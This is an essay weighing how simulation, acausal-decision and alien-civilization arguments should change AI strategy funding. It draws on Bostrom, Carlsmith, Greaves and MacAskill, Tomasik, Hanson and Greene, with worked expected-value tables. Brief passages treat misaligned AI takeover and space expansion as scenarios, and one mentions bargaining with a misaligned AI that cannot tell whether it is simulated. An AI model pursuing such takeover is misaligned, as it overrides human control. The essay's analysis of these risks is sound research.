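# How much weight simulation, acausal and alien arguments should have in AI strategy

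## The arguments and the decisions they could change

People who set priorities for advanced AI usually reason from facts about laboratories, governments and machines. A small body of philosophical work starts instead from claims about the wider universe: that we may live in a computer simulation, that our choices are evidence about the choices of similar agents too far away for us to affect, or that alien civilizations would use the space we leave empty. An *exotic cosmic argument* is any argument that draws a practical conclusion from claims of this kind. *AI strategy* means choosing which AI risks and opportunities to work on, and with what money, people and policies.

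Suppose the director of a foundation with 100 units of money plans to give 40 to preventing human extinction, 40 to aligning AI (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intended) and 20 to helping people alive today. A simulation argument would move money towards people alive today, because a simulated history may end long before any vast future arrives. An acausal argument, which is based on the idea that our choices are relevant to those of agents we cannot physically affect, would move money towards alignment, especially towards building AI systems that give some weight to what distant agents value. An alien argument would move money from extinction to alignment, because an extinct humanity leaves its region of space to aliens, while a misaligned AI could spread and occupy it.

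How far the money should move depends on why it was originally allocated as it was. People usually fund work on extinction and alignment because of its expected value, which is calculated by multiplying each possible outcome's value by its probability and adding the results. A 1% chance of saving a thousand lives has an expected value of ten lives, so someone who maximizes expected value prefers it to saving one life for certain.

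### The standard longtermist case

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, and strong longtermism holds that it is the overriding one. Joseph Carlsmith's *A Stranger Priority* (2022) splits the usual argument into two claims. The empirical claim is that people today can expect to improve the lives of a very large but finite number of future people. The normative claim is that this makes the long-term future the proper focus of moral attention.

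The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) is an early source for the empirical numbers. Bostrom assumed that the Virgo Supercluster has 10¹³ stars, that the resources of each star could support 10⁴² computer operations per second, and that running one human mind takes 10¹⁷ operations per second. On those assumptions, the region could support about 10³⁸ lives per century, which are lost if nobody settles it. Even counting only biological humans, at ten billion per star, he estimated that each second of delay loses over ten trillion potential lives.

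Bostrom concluded from such figures that avoiding catastrophe matters more than haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of some decades loses only a tiny fraction of the potential value, while a catastrophe can lose all of it. Reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) by one percentage point would justify a delay of over ten million years, since ten million is 1% of a billion.

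*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) compares spending on the long-term future with spending on insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life for around $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. Its main estimate of the expected number of future beings is 10²⁴, its low estimate is 10¹⁸ and its restricted estimate is 10¹⁴. The restricted estimate assumes that humanity stays on Earth, never creates digital minds and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species. The paper then estimates what $100 buys, in lives or their equivalent. The last column below, calculated here from the paper's figures, gives the expected number of future beings at which each kind of spending would only match bednets.

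| $100 spent on | Main estimate (10²⁴) | Low estimate (10¹⁸) | Restricted estimate (10¹⁴) | Future lives needed to match bednets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 | about 8 × 10¹⁶ |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 | about 10¹⁴ |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 | about 25 billion |

On these numbers, bednets would overtake AI safety only if an argument cut the expected future below 25 billion lives, or two and a half centuries at ten billion lives a century. The numbers for AI are the least well supported in the table. Greaves and MacAskill concede that no hard quantitative evidence exists. They assume a 0.1% chance of an AI-driven catastrophe within a century, and that a billion dollars of careful spending would remove 1% of that risk. If both percentages were 0.001%, $100 would save 0.001 lives on the restricted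 estimate, well below bednets. They call that combination unreasonable but admit that the issue is contentious. It is still contentious, and *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) includes both supporters and critics of longtermism.

The foundation has good reason to budget for extinction and alignment separately. An AI that seized control might settle the stars, in which case the future would hold a huge population with or without alignment, and alignment work would affect how well those lives go. Greaves and MacAskill point out that the case for alignment work therefore survives two objections that can defeat the case for preventing extinction. One is that happy lives that never begin are no loss, and the other is that we should expect the future to contain more bad than good.

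Moral premises can also change when AI should be developed. Bostrom's argument for safety over speed assumes that the goal is to maximize total well-being. He noted in 2003 that someone concerned only with people who exist, or will exist anyway, would have to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the deaths from old age that faster progress could prevent. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, models that second outlook and finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. He explicitly sets aside "simulation hypotheses and other arcane considerations", which makes the model tractable but does not show that those arguments are weak. He also warns in a note that factors outside the model matter to an all-things-considered answer.

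Most exotic arguments challenge the empirical claim. According to the simulation argument, if simulated observers like us are far more common than unsimulated ones, we are probably simulated. Carlsmith reasons that if we are, our descendants are much less likely to number in the trillions of trillions, since simulating them would take enormous computing resources. The possibility of aliens also challenges the claim, because aliens could change what would happen without us. Bostrom noted in a footnote to his 2003 paper that the larger the region one counts, the less certain it is that no other civilization will have settled part of it before humans could arrive.

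Acausal arguments add to the consequences we should consider when choosing an act, without changing our estimate of the size of our own future. Infinite ethics, the study of how to value outcomes in an infinite universe, challenges the normative claim. Carlsmith argues that if tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs are allowed to determine a decision, then possible infinite payoffs should take priority over the finite future on which longtermists usually base their case.

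### Considerations that overturn a plan

Bostrom calls an idea a *crucial consideration* if accepting it would change the direction or priority of one's efforts, and not just their details. EA Forum's *Crucial consideration* traces the concept to an article he wrote in 2007. Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, explains it with a hiker who is working out how much water to carry and what exact bearing to take, and then notices that the magnet in the compass has come loose, so the needle used to set the bearing may point anywhere.

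One such discovery would be manageable, but they come in series. Bostrom calls a series whose members point in opposite directions a *deliberation ladder*, and his example is funding for nanotechnology. Nanotechnology promises better medicine and clean energy, which is a reason to fund it. It could also yield new weapons of mass destruction, which is a reason not to. If responsible people hold back, irresponsible people will build it, which is again a reason to fund it. But the responsible people are already ahead, and extra money would only shorten the time to prepare, which is another reason not to. Bostrom adds several more steps and sees no reason to think the ladder ends where he stopped.

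He suspects the problem is worst for anyone who tries to do the most good on a cosmic scale. Billions of people have pursued health, family and a career and learned from the results, but nobody has had comparable feedback on steering a civilization through the next billion years.

### Reasoning from one's own existence

Two of the tools behind the exotic arguments need care because people who agree on all the physical evidence can still use them to reach opposite conclusions. One is a rule for treating one's own existence as evidence. Carlsmith illustrates the disagreement with a coin toss. You wake alone in a white room and read on the wall that God tossed a fair coin. If it landed heads, God created one person in a room like this; if it landed tails, God created a million people, each in such a room. How confident should you be that the coin landed heads?

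Both leading rules start with the prior probability of each possible world, which here is one half. The self-indication assumption (SIA) multiplies each prior by the number of observers in that world who have your evidence. Tails has a million such observers and heads has one, so the credence in heads drops to about one in a million. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) multiplies each prior by the share of a *reference class* that has your evidence. The reference class is the wider set of observers you might, in some sense, have been. Everyone in either world wakes in a white room, so that share is one in both worlds and the credence in heads stays at one half.

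SSA's answers can depend heavily on who belongs to the reference class. In another of Carlsmith's cases, God tosses a coin and creates one human and nine chimpanzees if it lands heads, or ten humans if it lands tails. You find that you are human. SIA gives heads a probability of one in eleven. SSA gives one in eleven if chimpanzees belong to the class and one half if they do not, and there is no agreed way to decide whether they belong.

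The rules bear directly on the standard longtermist case when applied to humanity. Suppose that human history will contain either 200 billion people or 200 trillion, and that the two seemed equally likely at first. With all humans as the reference class, SSA makes your position in the birth order a thousand times less likely in the larger history, so it shifts the odds a thousand to one towards the smaller. This is the Doomsday argument, and it is powerful because the penalty grows in proportion to the population. A future with a thousand times more people becomes a thousand times less likely, so it adds no more to the expected population than the small one does. A 90% chance that the future is short for some other reason would do much less to weaken the longtermist case, because the expected population would still be about 20 trillion.

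SIA avoids that penalty, since both histories contain the same number of people with your exact evidence, but it creates other difficulties. Carlsmith, who prefers SIA, says that it plausibly favours the hypothesis that we live in a simulation. It also favours a late "great filter", a step that stops most civilizations after they reach our stage and before they spread through space. Critics object that SIA would let a philosopher overrule a physicist's evidence from an armchair, simply because one theory implies more observers. Carlsmith thinks we should consider accepting this implication, given the faults of SSA. He also grants that a naive use of SIA makes us certain that there are infinitely many observers, which causes problems for any kind of anthropic reasoning.

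### Ranking acts by effects or by news

The other tool is a theory of rational choice. Causal decision theory ranks acts by how good their effects would be, while evidential decision theory ranks them by how good an outcome they would be evidence for. The theories mostly agree in everyday life, because acts that are evidence of good outcomes usually also cause them.

They part in a case that Wiblin, Rodriguez and Harris (2023), in *Joe Carlsmith on navigating serious philosophical confusion*, present as the one Carlsmith finds most persuasive. You are a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself. Someone makes a perfect copy of you, takes it far away and gives it exactly the same inputs. Each of you can either send the other a million dollars or keep a thousand for yourself. The payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma:

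| | Your twin sends | Your twin keeps |
|---|---|---|
| You send | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You keep | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A causal decision theorist argues that you should keep the money, because your act cannot affect the twin's and keeping leaves you $1,000 richer whatever the twin does. An evidential decision theorist replies that the two of you will do the same thing, which rules out the two outcomes in which your choices differ. Sending the money is therefore evidence that you will receive a million, while keeping it is evidence that you will get only a thousand. Carlsmith favours sending. If you draw a kitten on your whiteboard, the twin draws the same kitten, and he considers this a form of control over the twin's behaviour even though no signal passes between you.

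The match need not be perfect. If your twin makes the same choice as you with probability *p*, whichever way you choose, sending has the higher evidential expected value whenever *p* exceeds 50.05%, because the gift is a thousand times the size of the sum kept. Acausal arguments can therefore seem strong even for loosely similar agents, provided they can do a great deal for one another while giving up little. But the arguments are fragile because they require grounds for thinking that the correlation exists and runs in the helpful direction, and nobody can check this among agents beyond the reach of any signal. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds* (ECL) is the proposal to act on such correlations anyway, by benefiting the values of distant agents because doing so is evidence that they benefit yours. Carlsmith himself regards it as a wild consequence of his view that it might be sensible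 to act in the hope of improving universes one can never touch, or even the past.

### Three effects on a priority

An argument can make a priority less important without changing which priority comes first. If the foundation's director becomes 90% sure that we live in a short-lived simulation, the expected size of the future falls to a tenth. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, $100 of AI safety work then buys the equivalent of a hundred billion lives instead of a trillion, which is still far more than $100 of bednets buys. Carlsmith leaves open whether simulation arguments block longtermism or only lower the expected value of acting on it. The answer depends partly on whether the discount is constant or grows with the size of the future.

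An argument changes the order of priorities only if it discounts some more than others. Moving from the main estimate to the restricted one puts pandemic preparedness just behind bednets, while AI safety remains well ahead. The alien argument also discounts unevenly, because it weakens the case for preventing extinction more than the case for preventing misaligned AI. A director who accepts it might think the future somewhat less important than before and still raise the alignment budget.

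An argument is most disruptive when it reverses the sign of an action's value, because more effort then does more harm. If the future of civilization would be bad in expectation, preventing extinction is no longer a benefit, as Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge. Bostrom imagines a secretary in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a mailing list that makes everyone slightly more efficient. If faster progress in AI leaves less time to make it safe, the mailing list may make the world worse in expectation. He advises settling whether one wants more or less of something, such as progress in computer hardware, before asking how much one could change it.

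The foundation's director can first ask how an argument, if sound, would change the split of 40, 40 and 20. If it would change nothing, she doesn't need to study it further for this decision. If it would change something, she can ask whether its conclusion depends on a tiny probability of a vast payoff. If it does, accepting it would commit her to fanaticism, the view that even a tiny chance of a good outcome is better than any sure good, provided the outcome is good enough. She can also ask whether the estimate itself is trustworthy, and how far to follow a line of reasoning whose conclusions grow stranger at each step, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra compares to a train to crazy town. If she practises worldview diversification, dividing her money among several credible sets of assumptions, she can then consider how much to allot to the argument, and whether to move that money now, spend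 it on research first, or wait.

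## Estimating what a simulation argument would change

Before the foundation's director moves any money because of a simulation argument, she needs to estimate how likely we are to live in a simulation and how much that possibility lowers the value of long-term work relative to helping people now. The second estimate matters more, because long-term work can remain far more valuable even if we are probably simulated.

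### How likely we are to be simulated

The best-known argument is the one Bostrom published in 2003. He assumed that a computer running the right processes would be conscious, and that advanced civilizations would have computing power to spare. According to Carlsmith, Bostrom put the cost of a realistic simulation of human history at 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations, and the speed of a computer with the mass of a planet at about 10⁴² operations per second. Such a computer could run through all of human history at least a million times in one second. Bostrom concluded that at least one of these claims must be true:

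- Almost no civilizations at our stage reach technological maturity.
- Almost no technologically mature civilizations spend a noticeable share of their resources on simulating their ancestors.
- Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

Bostrom reasoned that if almost everyone like us lives in a simulation, then we almost certainly do too, because we have no evidence that sets us apart. But his argument does not establish which of the three claims is true, so anyone who wants a probability has to divide their belief among them. In his 2003 paper, he suggested an even split, which puts the chance that we are simulated at about a third. In 2008 he suggested something like 20%, and in later interviews he declined to give a number. The philosopher David Chalmers has put the chance above 25%.

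One objection is that the computing estimates come from studying the world around us, and if that world is a simulation, they may be wrong about the world outside it. Bostrom also supposed that simulators would save effort by leaving out the inside of the Earth and compressing distant stars. Carlsmith calls the resulting problem selective scepticism, a term from the philosopher Jonathan Birch. If we must doubt that the stars are real, it is unclear why we should trust our estimates of what computers can do.

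Carlsmith's version of the argument needs no estimate of computing power. Suppose you are one of ten people who wake up in identical white rooms. Nine of the ten are simulated, and each person has a random number from one to ten written on their hand. Yours is 3. That number is no evidence about whether you are simulated, so you should be 90% confident that you are. Carlsmith concludes from such cases that you cannot believe both that most people with experiences like yours are simulated and that you are probably an exception. If you give 20% credence to a world with 999,999 simulated people like you for every unsimulated one, your credence that you are an unsimulated person in that world can be at most one in five million.

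The constraint does not show how likely such worlds are. But it does mean that anyone confident that we are unsimulated has to expect that few simulations of people like us will ever exist, perhaps because civilizations like ours rarely last long enough to create them.

*Simulation Expectation* (Thomas 2024) argues for a much higher probability. Suppose that, if we are unsimulated, there is a 90% chance that no simulated people like us exist and a 10% chance that there are a hundred for each unsimulated person. The expected ratio is then ten, and Thomas proves that the odds that we are simulated must be at least ten to one. The 90% and 10% chances correspond to a weight of nine for our being unsimulated in a world without simulations and a weight of one for our being unsimulated in a world full of them. In the world full of simulations, we are a hundred times more likely to be simulated than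 not, so our being simulated gets a weight of 100. The total is 100 for being simulated and ten against, so a 10% chance of a world full of simulations, if we are unsimulated, implies a probability of about 91% that we are simulated.

Carlsmith replies that we could reject the starting point and instead give 10% credence to the world full of simulations before assuming anything about our own place in it. Nearly all of that 10% then goes to being simulated, so our overall credence in being simulated stays just under 10%. The drawback is that if we somehow learned that we were unsimulated, our credence that our descendants will run many simulations would have to fall from 10% to about 0.1%, although we had learned nothing new about computers or what our descendants will want.

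Thomas identifies another way to resist his conclusion. We ordinarily claim to know that the universe is more than ten billion years old and mostly lifeless, but most simulated worlds would probably only look that way. If we do know this, and not just that the universe looks that way, we have strong evidence that we are unsimulated. Thomas tentatively suggests that when appearances as a whole favour being simulated, they may prevent us from knowing that the universe is as old as it seems. The choice between 10% and 91% therefore depends partly on an unsettled question about what counts as evidence.

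### Comparing far-future work with short-term work

Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, estimates what the possibility of simulation would do to priorities. He treats a person as all of her copies at once, where a copy is anything whose decisions mirror hers. He assumes that most simulated histories end early, so work aimed at the far future pays off only for her unsimulated copies. Work aimed at the short term helps someone wherever a copy does it. His formula is

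L/S = (T × D) / (E/N + F)

where

- L and S are the expected values of aiming the same effort at the far future and at the short term;
- E is the amount of experience on Earth over the next century or two, measured in human life-years and weighted by the complexity of the minds that have it;
- N is the amount of experience, in the same units, that an average civilization on the verge of colonizing space will go on to create;
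- T is how much more it matters to influence a unit of future experience than a unit of present experience, since future minds may feel more intensely and be easier to influence;
- D is a discount for the difficulty of improving the far future reliably;
- F is the share of N that goes to detailed simulations of planets at about our stage.

The formula divides the value of far-future work by the value of short-term work, counting one real Earth and its simulated counterparts. Far-future work on the real Earth is worth N × T × D. Simulations of our stage contain N × F of experience, and each simulated Earth contains E, so there are N × F / E simulated Earths. Short-term work is worth E on the real Earth and E on each simulated one, or E + N × F in total.

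The size of the future therefore matters much less than longtermists usually assume, because a future ten times larger also contains ten times as many simulated Earths. Once F is much larger than E/N, increasing N raises the value of short-term and far-future work in almost the same proportion, and their ratio approaches T × D / F.

Tomasik sets D at 10⁻³, the product of two discounts. The first is 0.1, because it is harder to know whether an action will help in the long run. He might be 75% confident that an action will reduce wild-animal populations soon, but only 53% confident that another will improve the far future. The second is 0.01, because later generations or an advanced AI may override whatever we achieve.

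Tomasik sets T at 10⁴ by supposing that 0.01% of future experience will, in expectation, be 100 million times as intense as experience on Earth today. He sets F at 10⁻⁶ by supposing that 10⁻⁴ of future experience will be in simulations of ancestors, and that 1% of those simulations will cover our stage. The table uses 10⁻³⁰ for E/N, which he mentions as a rough possibility. The first two rows use his values of T and D with and without simulations, and the other rows vary T or F.

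| T | D | F | Far-future value ÷ short-term value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁻³ | 0 | 10³¹ |
| 10⁴ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁷ |
| 10⁴ | 10⁻³ | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 |
| 1 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 1 |
| 1 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | 0.1 |

By Tomasik's estimates, simulations cut the advantage of far-future work by a factor of 10²⁴, but it remains ten million times better than short-term work. Short-term work is better only if F is larger than T × D. This cannot happen on his estimates, because his T × D is 10 and F is a share that cannot exceed 1. If future experience were no more intense or controllable than ours, T would be 1, and short-term work would be better if F exceeded 10⁻³.

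A T near 1 is plausible. Tomasik says that T would be close to 1 if most simulations served historical or scientific research, and his higher figure depends on a guess about extraordinarily intense minds. An F above 10⁻³ is harder to defend, because it would mean that more than a thousandth of all future experience replays our stage of history. Such an F would be over a thousand times Tomasik's estimate. He had already set that estimate above the value he thought most likely, to allow for a small chance that F is very large.

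The online discussion *Are we so good to simulate* includes a dispute over how many simulations to expect. One side argues that a civilization with finite resources could do astronomically many things that each use few resources, but will do only a few of them. The other side replies that even a handful of simulations would leave us unsure whether we are in one, because there is only one original history. Under Tomasik's formula, that uncertainty might matter little. Nine simulated Earths for each real one would make us 90% likely to be simulated, but would only reduce the advantage of far-future work from 10³¹ to 10³⁰. Reducing it to 10⁷ would take about 10²⁴ simulated Earths for each real one.

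The appropriate discount also depends on the kind of AI work. Tomasik allows that preventing extinction may deserve a smaller discount, because its benefit does not depend on later generations keeping our values. Without the factor of 0.01, D is 0.1 and the ratio rises from 10⁷ to 10⁹. The discount for alignment depends on whether an AI system's goals last. Tomasik wrote in 2016 that generations might pass before AI reaches human-level generality, and that even then its goals might drift. Someone who expects such systems soon, with stable goals, could remove most of the 0.01 discount for alignment too. If they expect drift, they should keep the discount, which gives them a reason to favour preventing extinction over alignment.

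### Counting one copy or all of them

Tomasik's result does not require confidence that we are simulated. Suppose there is a 1% chance that simulations of our stage are common, with F at 10⁻⁶, and a 99% chance that there are none. If they are common, there are 10²⁴ simulated Earths for each real one. Someone who counts all her copies expects each short-term good deed to happen about 10²² times. Far-future work on the real Earth is worth 10³¹ times a single short-term deed, so it is still worth 10⁹ times as much as the deed summed over all those copies.

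Someone who counts herself as a single copy gets a very different answer. She has about a 99% chance of being unsimulated, in which case far-future work is worth 10³¹ times as much as short-term work. Her short-term work helps one Earth whether she is simulated or not. The possibility of simulation therefore reduces the value of far-future work by only about 1%, and the ratio stays near 10³¹. Even a one-third chance of being simulated, from Bostrom's even split, would reduce that value by only about a third.

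Tomasik prefers to count all the copies because they run the same decision process and so must all make the same choice. This resembles the case of the two AI twins, and people who would keep the money there have little reason to accept his method. But for any fixed value of F, he gets the same ratio by treating a person as a single copy and using ordinary causal reasoning. The two methods give different answers here because F is uncertain.

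Even a person who counts herself as one copy can end up with a ratio of 10⁹. If her 1% credence that simulations are common is conditional on our being unsimulated, Thomas's argument makes the odds that she is simulated at least 10²² to one. Her chance of influencing a real future is then at most about 10⁻²². Multiplying this by 10³¹ gives a ratio of 10⁹ or less. Reasoning with SIA from a 1% prior would give the same figure. The ratio stays near 10³¹ only if she counts herself as one copy and also keeps her credence that simulations are common at 1%, despite Thomas's argument and SIA.

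One could also defend the larger figure by denying that repeated benefits add up. On this view, giving bednets to a million nearly identical people may not be much better than giving one to a single person. This would favour long-term work, because the far future probably contains more varied minds. Tomasik rejects the view, citing Bostrom's argument that in an infinite universe every possible human experience occurs somewhere whatever we do, so if duplicates added nothing, no act could make the world better or worse. Tomasik's calculation also depends on the simulated brains being similar enough to ours to make the same choices, though he thinks small differences in individual neurons would not prevent this.

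### Whether most simulations are short

The conclusion that far-future work has an effect only on the real Earth depends on the assumption that simulated histories end early. Tomasik gives several reasons for this assumption. A simulator can run many short simulations with the computing resources needed for one long one. Long simulations drift further from the history they are meant to reproduce as errors accumulate. Most computer processes and companies last a short time and a few last very long, and he expects simulations to follow a similar pattern. Simulators should also be interested in the period just before a civilization spreads through space, because so much depends on it.

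These reasons are guesses about the motives of unknown beings. Tomasik considers a case where computing power outside our world is unlimited and scientists there run every possible history from beginning to end. He says most of our copies might still be in short simulations, because advanced civilizations inside the long histories would want to run simulations of their own.

His calculation depends less on this assumption than it seems to. A civilization whose future contains N units of experience can't simulate more than N, so simulated far futures can at most roughly double what is at stake in the real one. Long simulations matter mainly because they leave less computing power for short ones, which makes F smaller. If a civilization runs only long simulations, and our stage accounts for 10⁻²⁰ of the experience in each, then F is 10⁻²⁰. With Tomasik's values of T and D, far-future work is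 then better by a factor of 10²¹. Tomasik considers it unreasonable to be confident that F is that small, since a few short simulations among many long ones would raise it.

Simulated people might also have effects outside their simulation if the simulators learned something from them. Tomasik thinks this gives little practical guidance. Simulators with advanced AI would have better ways to investigate the universe than simulating primates. One simulation among thousands would add little to what they knew, and the simulators might have goals we would not want to advance.

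Someone who once considered only her unsimulated copies when making decisions could come to give her simulated copies about equal weight. One reason is that other universes may have much more computing power than ours. Simulators may also have motives besides curiosity about their ancestors, such as studying how superintelligent AIs behave or collecting philosophical ideas. And influence over the real future is worth less if people seem likely to develop advanced AI without paying attention to the questions that matter most. She might therefore write about AI partly for the simulators, hoping they would use ideas that people here ignored. But it is unclear how to compare universes with different amounts of computing power, especially if some have no limit, so giving both kinds of copies equal weight is closer to a personal judgement than to an estimate.

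### Living more for today

The economist Robin Hanson drew a more direct lesson than Tomasik did, in a passage that Tomasik quotes. Hanson reasons that our world is more likely to end soon if it is simulated and few simulations run through all of human history. He concludes that, other things being equal, we should care less about our own future and humanity's, and "live more for today".

Hanson's advice follows if the value of a plan depends only on how likely we are to be around when its benefits arrive. Someone who saves for retirement should save a little less if she thinks her world may end first. The advice is weaker when the benefits could be enormous, because even after she discounts them for that risk, they may still outweigh anything she could do today. In one reply that Tomasik records, we are like a person who thinks he is Napoleon. Almost everyone with that belief is in a mental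 institution, but he should still act like Napoleon, because if he is right, his actions matter greatly. That reply works if he reasons as a single copy, but if he counts every copy, he has to add up what all the supposed Napoleons could do for the people around them.

Living for today also may not mean helping the world's poor, since a small simulation might not include them. Hanson imagines a simulation of one night at a turn-of-the-millennium party, containing only the guests and perhaps a few people visible from the building. People in such a simulation can't help anyone in Ethiopia, because it doesn't include Ethiopia. With the computing power needed to simulate everyone on Earth, a simulator could create about seven billion simulations of one person alone. Tomasik gives these cases limited weight, because few simulators would want huge numbers of copies of one particular person, and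 faking that person's friends convincingly may require simulating them too. But he grants that small simulations give slightly more reason to help people one can observe directly.

An AI strategist who took Hanson's advice could still work on AI safety, because an AI catastrophe could kill people who are alive today. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, which include a 0.1% chance of such a catastrophe within a century, $100 of safety work reduces the probability of catastrophe by one in a trillion. If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, that $100 saves 0.008 lives in expectation, about a third as many as it would save if spent on bednets.

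If the chance of catastrophe were 1% instead of 0.1%, and spending removed the same fraction of the risk, $100 would save 0.08 lives, about three times as many as bednets, counting only people alive today. In a simulation, the work would save those lives only if the simulation lasted until the catastrophe could occur, so work on dangers expected within ten years would lose less of its value than work on dangers expected in eighty. Hanson's advice would count most against projects whose benefits come only after a safe transition to advanced AI, such as planning how to govern distant settlements in space.

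### The risk of termination

*The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* (Greene, 2018) warns that creating simulations, or testing whether we live in one, could cause our simulators to shut us down. Greene's reason is that every computation inside a simulation uses computing power outside it. If simulated people run simulations whose inhabitants run more simulations, the program may never finish, or may exhaust the computer it runs on. In a 2006 article quoted by Tomasik, Jenkins calculates that if each simulation ran a million others, sixteen levels would contain 10⁹⁶ simulations, which is 10,000 times the estimated number of bits available for computation in the universe.

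Programmers today usually terminate a program of this kind. Greene considers whether advanced simulators would alter it instead, for instance by making their simulated people lose interest in building simulations. But researchers studying what would have happened if history had gone differently need people who behave realistically, so such changes could make the results useless. Greene also thinks the danger would be greatest just as we were about to start our own simulations. We would then know that civilizations can reach this stage and want to simulate their ancestors, which would make the hypothesis that we are simulated the most likely of Bostrom's three. Choosing not to start would make that hypothesis less likely, so the size of the risk depends partly on the decision it is meant to inform. Greene concludes that there is reason to doubt that simulation technology has positive expected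 value.

The same concern applies to physics experiments. In 2012, a group led by Martin Savage at the University of Washington described possible tests of whether the universe is a simulation. Greene argues that any decision to run them should take the risk of termination into account.

Thomas disputes the claim that running simulations would show that we are simulated. Suppose an unsimulated civilization creates 100 simulated worlds, each of those creates 100 more, and the process stops there. Then 99% of simulated worlds contain no simulations, so finding many simulations running in our own world could be evidence that we are not in one. If we knew only that simulations seemed to be running, that would favour our being simulated only if such an appearance were more likely inside a simulation than outside one, and Thomas sees no reason to think it would be. His objection weakens Greene's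 argument that the danger of termination peaks when we begin running simulations, but a simulated civilization could still overload the computer it runs on. Greene grants that present programming habits may be a poor guide to what advanced simulators would do, and treats termination as one possibility among many.

The most troubling version for AI applies even if simulations are never nested. Greene quotes Bostrom's suggestion that simulating even one technologically mature civilization might take too much computing power, in which case our simulation would end as we approached that stage. Advanced AI could then bring on termination by using more computing power. Thomas mentions restricting technological progress as a possible way to reduce the danger. Slower AI development would give every simulated copy of our world more years if the simulation ends when it needs too much computing power,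 but would gain nothing if it ends on a fixed date. An unsimulated civilization that slowed down would lose little of its long-term value, by Bostrom's reasoning about delay, but people alive today might lose cures or longer lives. We have no evidence about which triggers simulators use, or whether they use any, so termination adds at most a small reason for delay to the stronger reasons from ordinary AI risk.

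A narrower precaution would be for AI developers to agree not to run detailed simulations of human history until people understand the risk better. Developers would give up almost nothing while nobody can run such simulations, and the foundation would not have to change its 40/40/20 split. A permanent ban would be harder to justify. In *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, Saad (2023) expects simulation technology both to pose catastrophic risks and to offer ways of reducing them. One proposed use is bargaining with a misaligned AI that can't tell whether it is being simulated. Waiting also depends on someone being around later to decide, which people in a short simulation can't count on.

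## Estimating what alien civilizations would change

According to the alien argument, human extinction would leave our region of space to aliens, while a misaligned AI might keep them out. How much money should therefore move from preventing extinction to alignment depends on how much of that space aliens would settle and how well they would use it. The argument is also a reason for the foundation's director to consider a new goal, which is to stop a misaligned AI from becoming a *space-faring civilization*, meaning a biological or AI-led civilization that spreads through space and uses its resources.

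### A simple comparison

Suppose the space that Earth's descendants could settle is worth 1 if it is used well. Suppose also that aliens would eventually settle 70% of it if we never arrived and use it equally well, and that a misaligned AI would take all of it and create nothing of value. Extinction then leaves 0.7, so preventing it gains 0.3. A takeover by the AI leaves nothing, so preventing it gains 1. Preventing the takeover is therefore worth about 3.3 times as much as preventing extinction (1/0.3). Without aliens, the two would be worth the same.

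The table varies these assumptions. Here *q* is the share of our space that aliens would take, *a* is how good their use of it would be compared with ours, and *m* is how good the AI's use would be. Preventing extinction gains 1 − *qa*, and preventing the takeover gains 1 − *m*.

| *q* | *a* | *m* | Gain from preventing extinction | Gain from preventing takeover | Takeover ÷ extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
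| 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 3.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.65 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 0.7 | −1 | 0 | 1.7 | 1 | 0.6 |

If aliens would do as much harm as we would do good, preventing extinction becomes the more valuable of the two. The ratio also doesn't account for cost. It compares the value of preventing each catastrophe entirely, but a dollar may do much more to prevent one than the other.

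### How many civilizations to expect

We have seen no sign of alien life, which researchers call the Fermi observation. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) argue in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* that aliens are nevertheless common on the largest scales. They assume that life must pass several hard steps to reach our level, each of which usually takes far longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance that a planet completes *n* hard steps within a time *T* is then proportional to *T*ⁿ. If *n* is six, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. Many stars will last far longer than the Sun, so most advanced life should appear long after us. Hanson and colleagues calculate that over 99% of it should, unless there are both fewer than three hard steps and no planets that stay habitable for more than 50 billion years.

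Hanson and colleagues argue that we arrived early because civilizations like ours can arise only in empty space, and "loud" civilizations will eventually fill the universe. Loud civilizations expand fast, last long and visibly change the space they hold. The model has three parameters. Hanson and colleagues estimate the number of hard steps from the history of life on Earth, and the rate at which loud civilizations appear by treating our own arrival date as typical. They infer that these civilizations expand at a large fraction of the speed of light, because we would otherwise see some of their territory in the sky. They conclude that loud civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, that each will eventually hold between 10⁵ and 3 × 10⁷ galaxies, and that we could meet them in 200 million to two billion years.

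Alternatively, planets around long-lived stars may be uninhabitable, perhaps because of stellar flares, in which case we are not early and there is no need to posit a deadline. Hanson and colleagues reply that this assumes advanced life can arise only in conditions much like Earth's. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) challenges the assumption that expanding civilizations would be visible, and suggests that machines could spread quietly. If so, the empty sky is weaker evidence against nearby aliens, and some of the space we hope to settle may already be occupied.

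*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) accounts for the full uncertainty about each step towards intelligent life and finds a large probability that there is little or no alien life, even with optimistic estimates from the literature. Ord later told the philosopher William MacAskill that he thought we were probably alone in the part of the universe we can affect.

Finnveden (2019), in *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, starts from almost the same estimates as Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, but reaches a very different conclusion by treating our existence as evidence. He illustrates the reasoning with three hypotheses about the observable universe, which has about 10²² stars:

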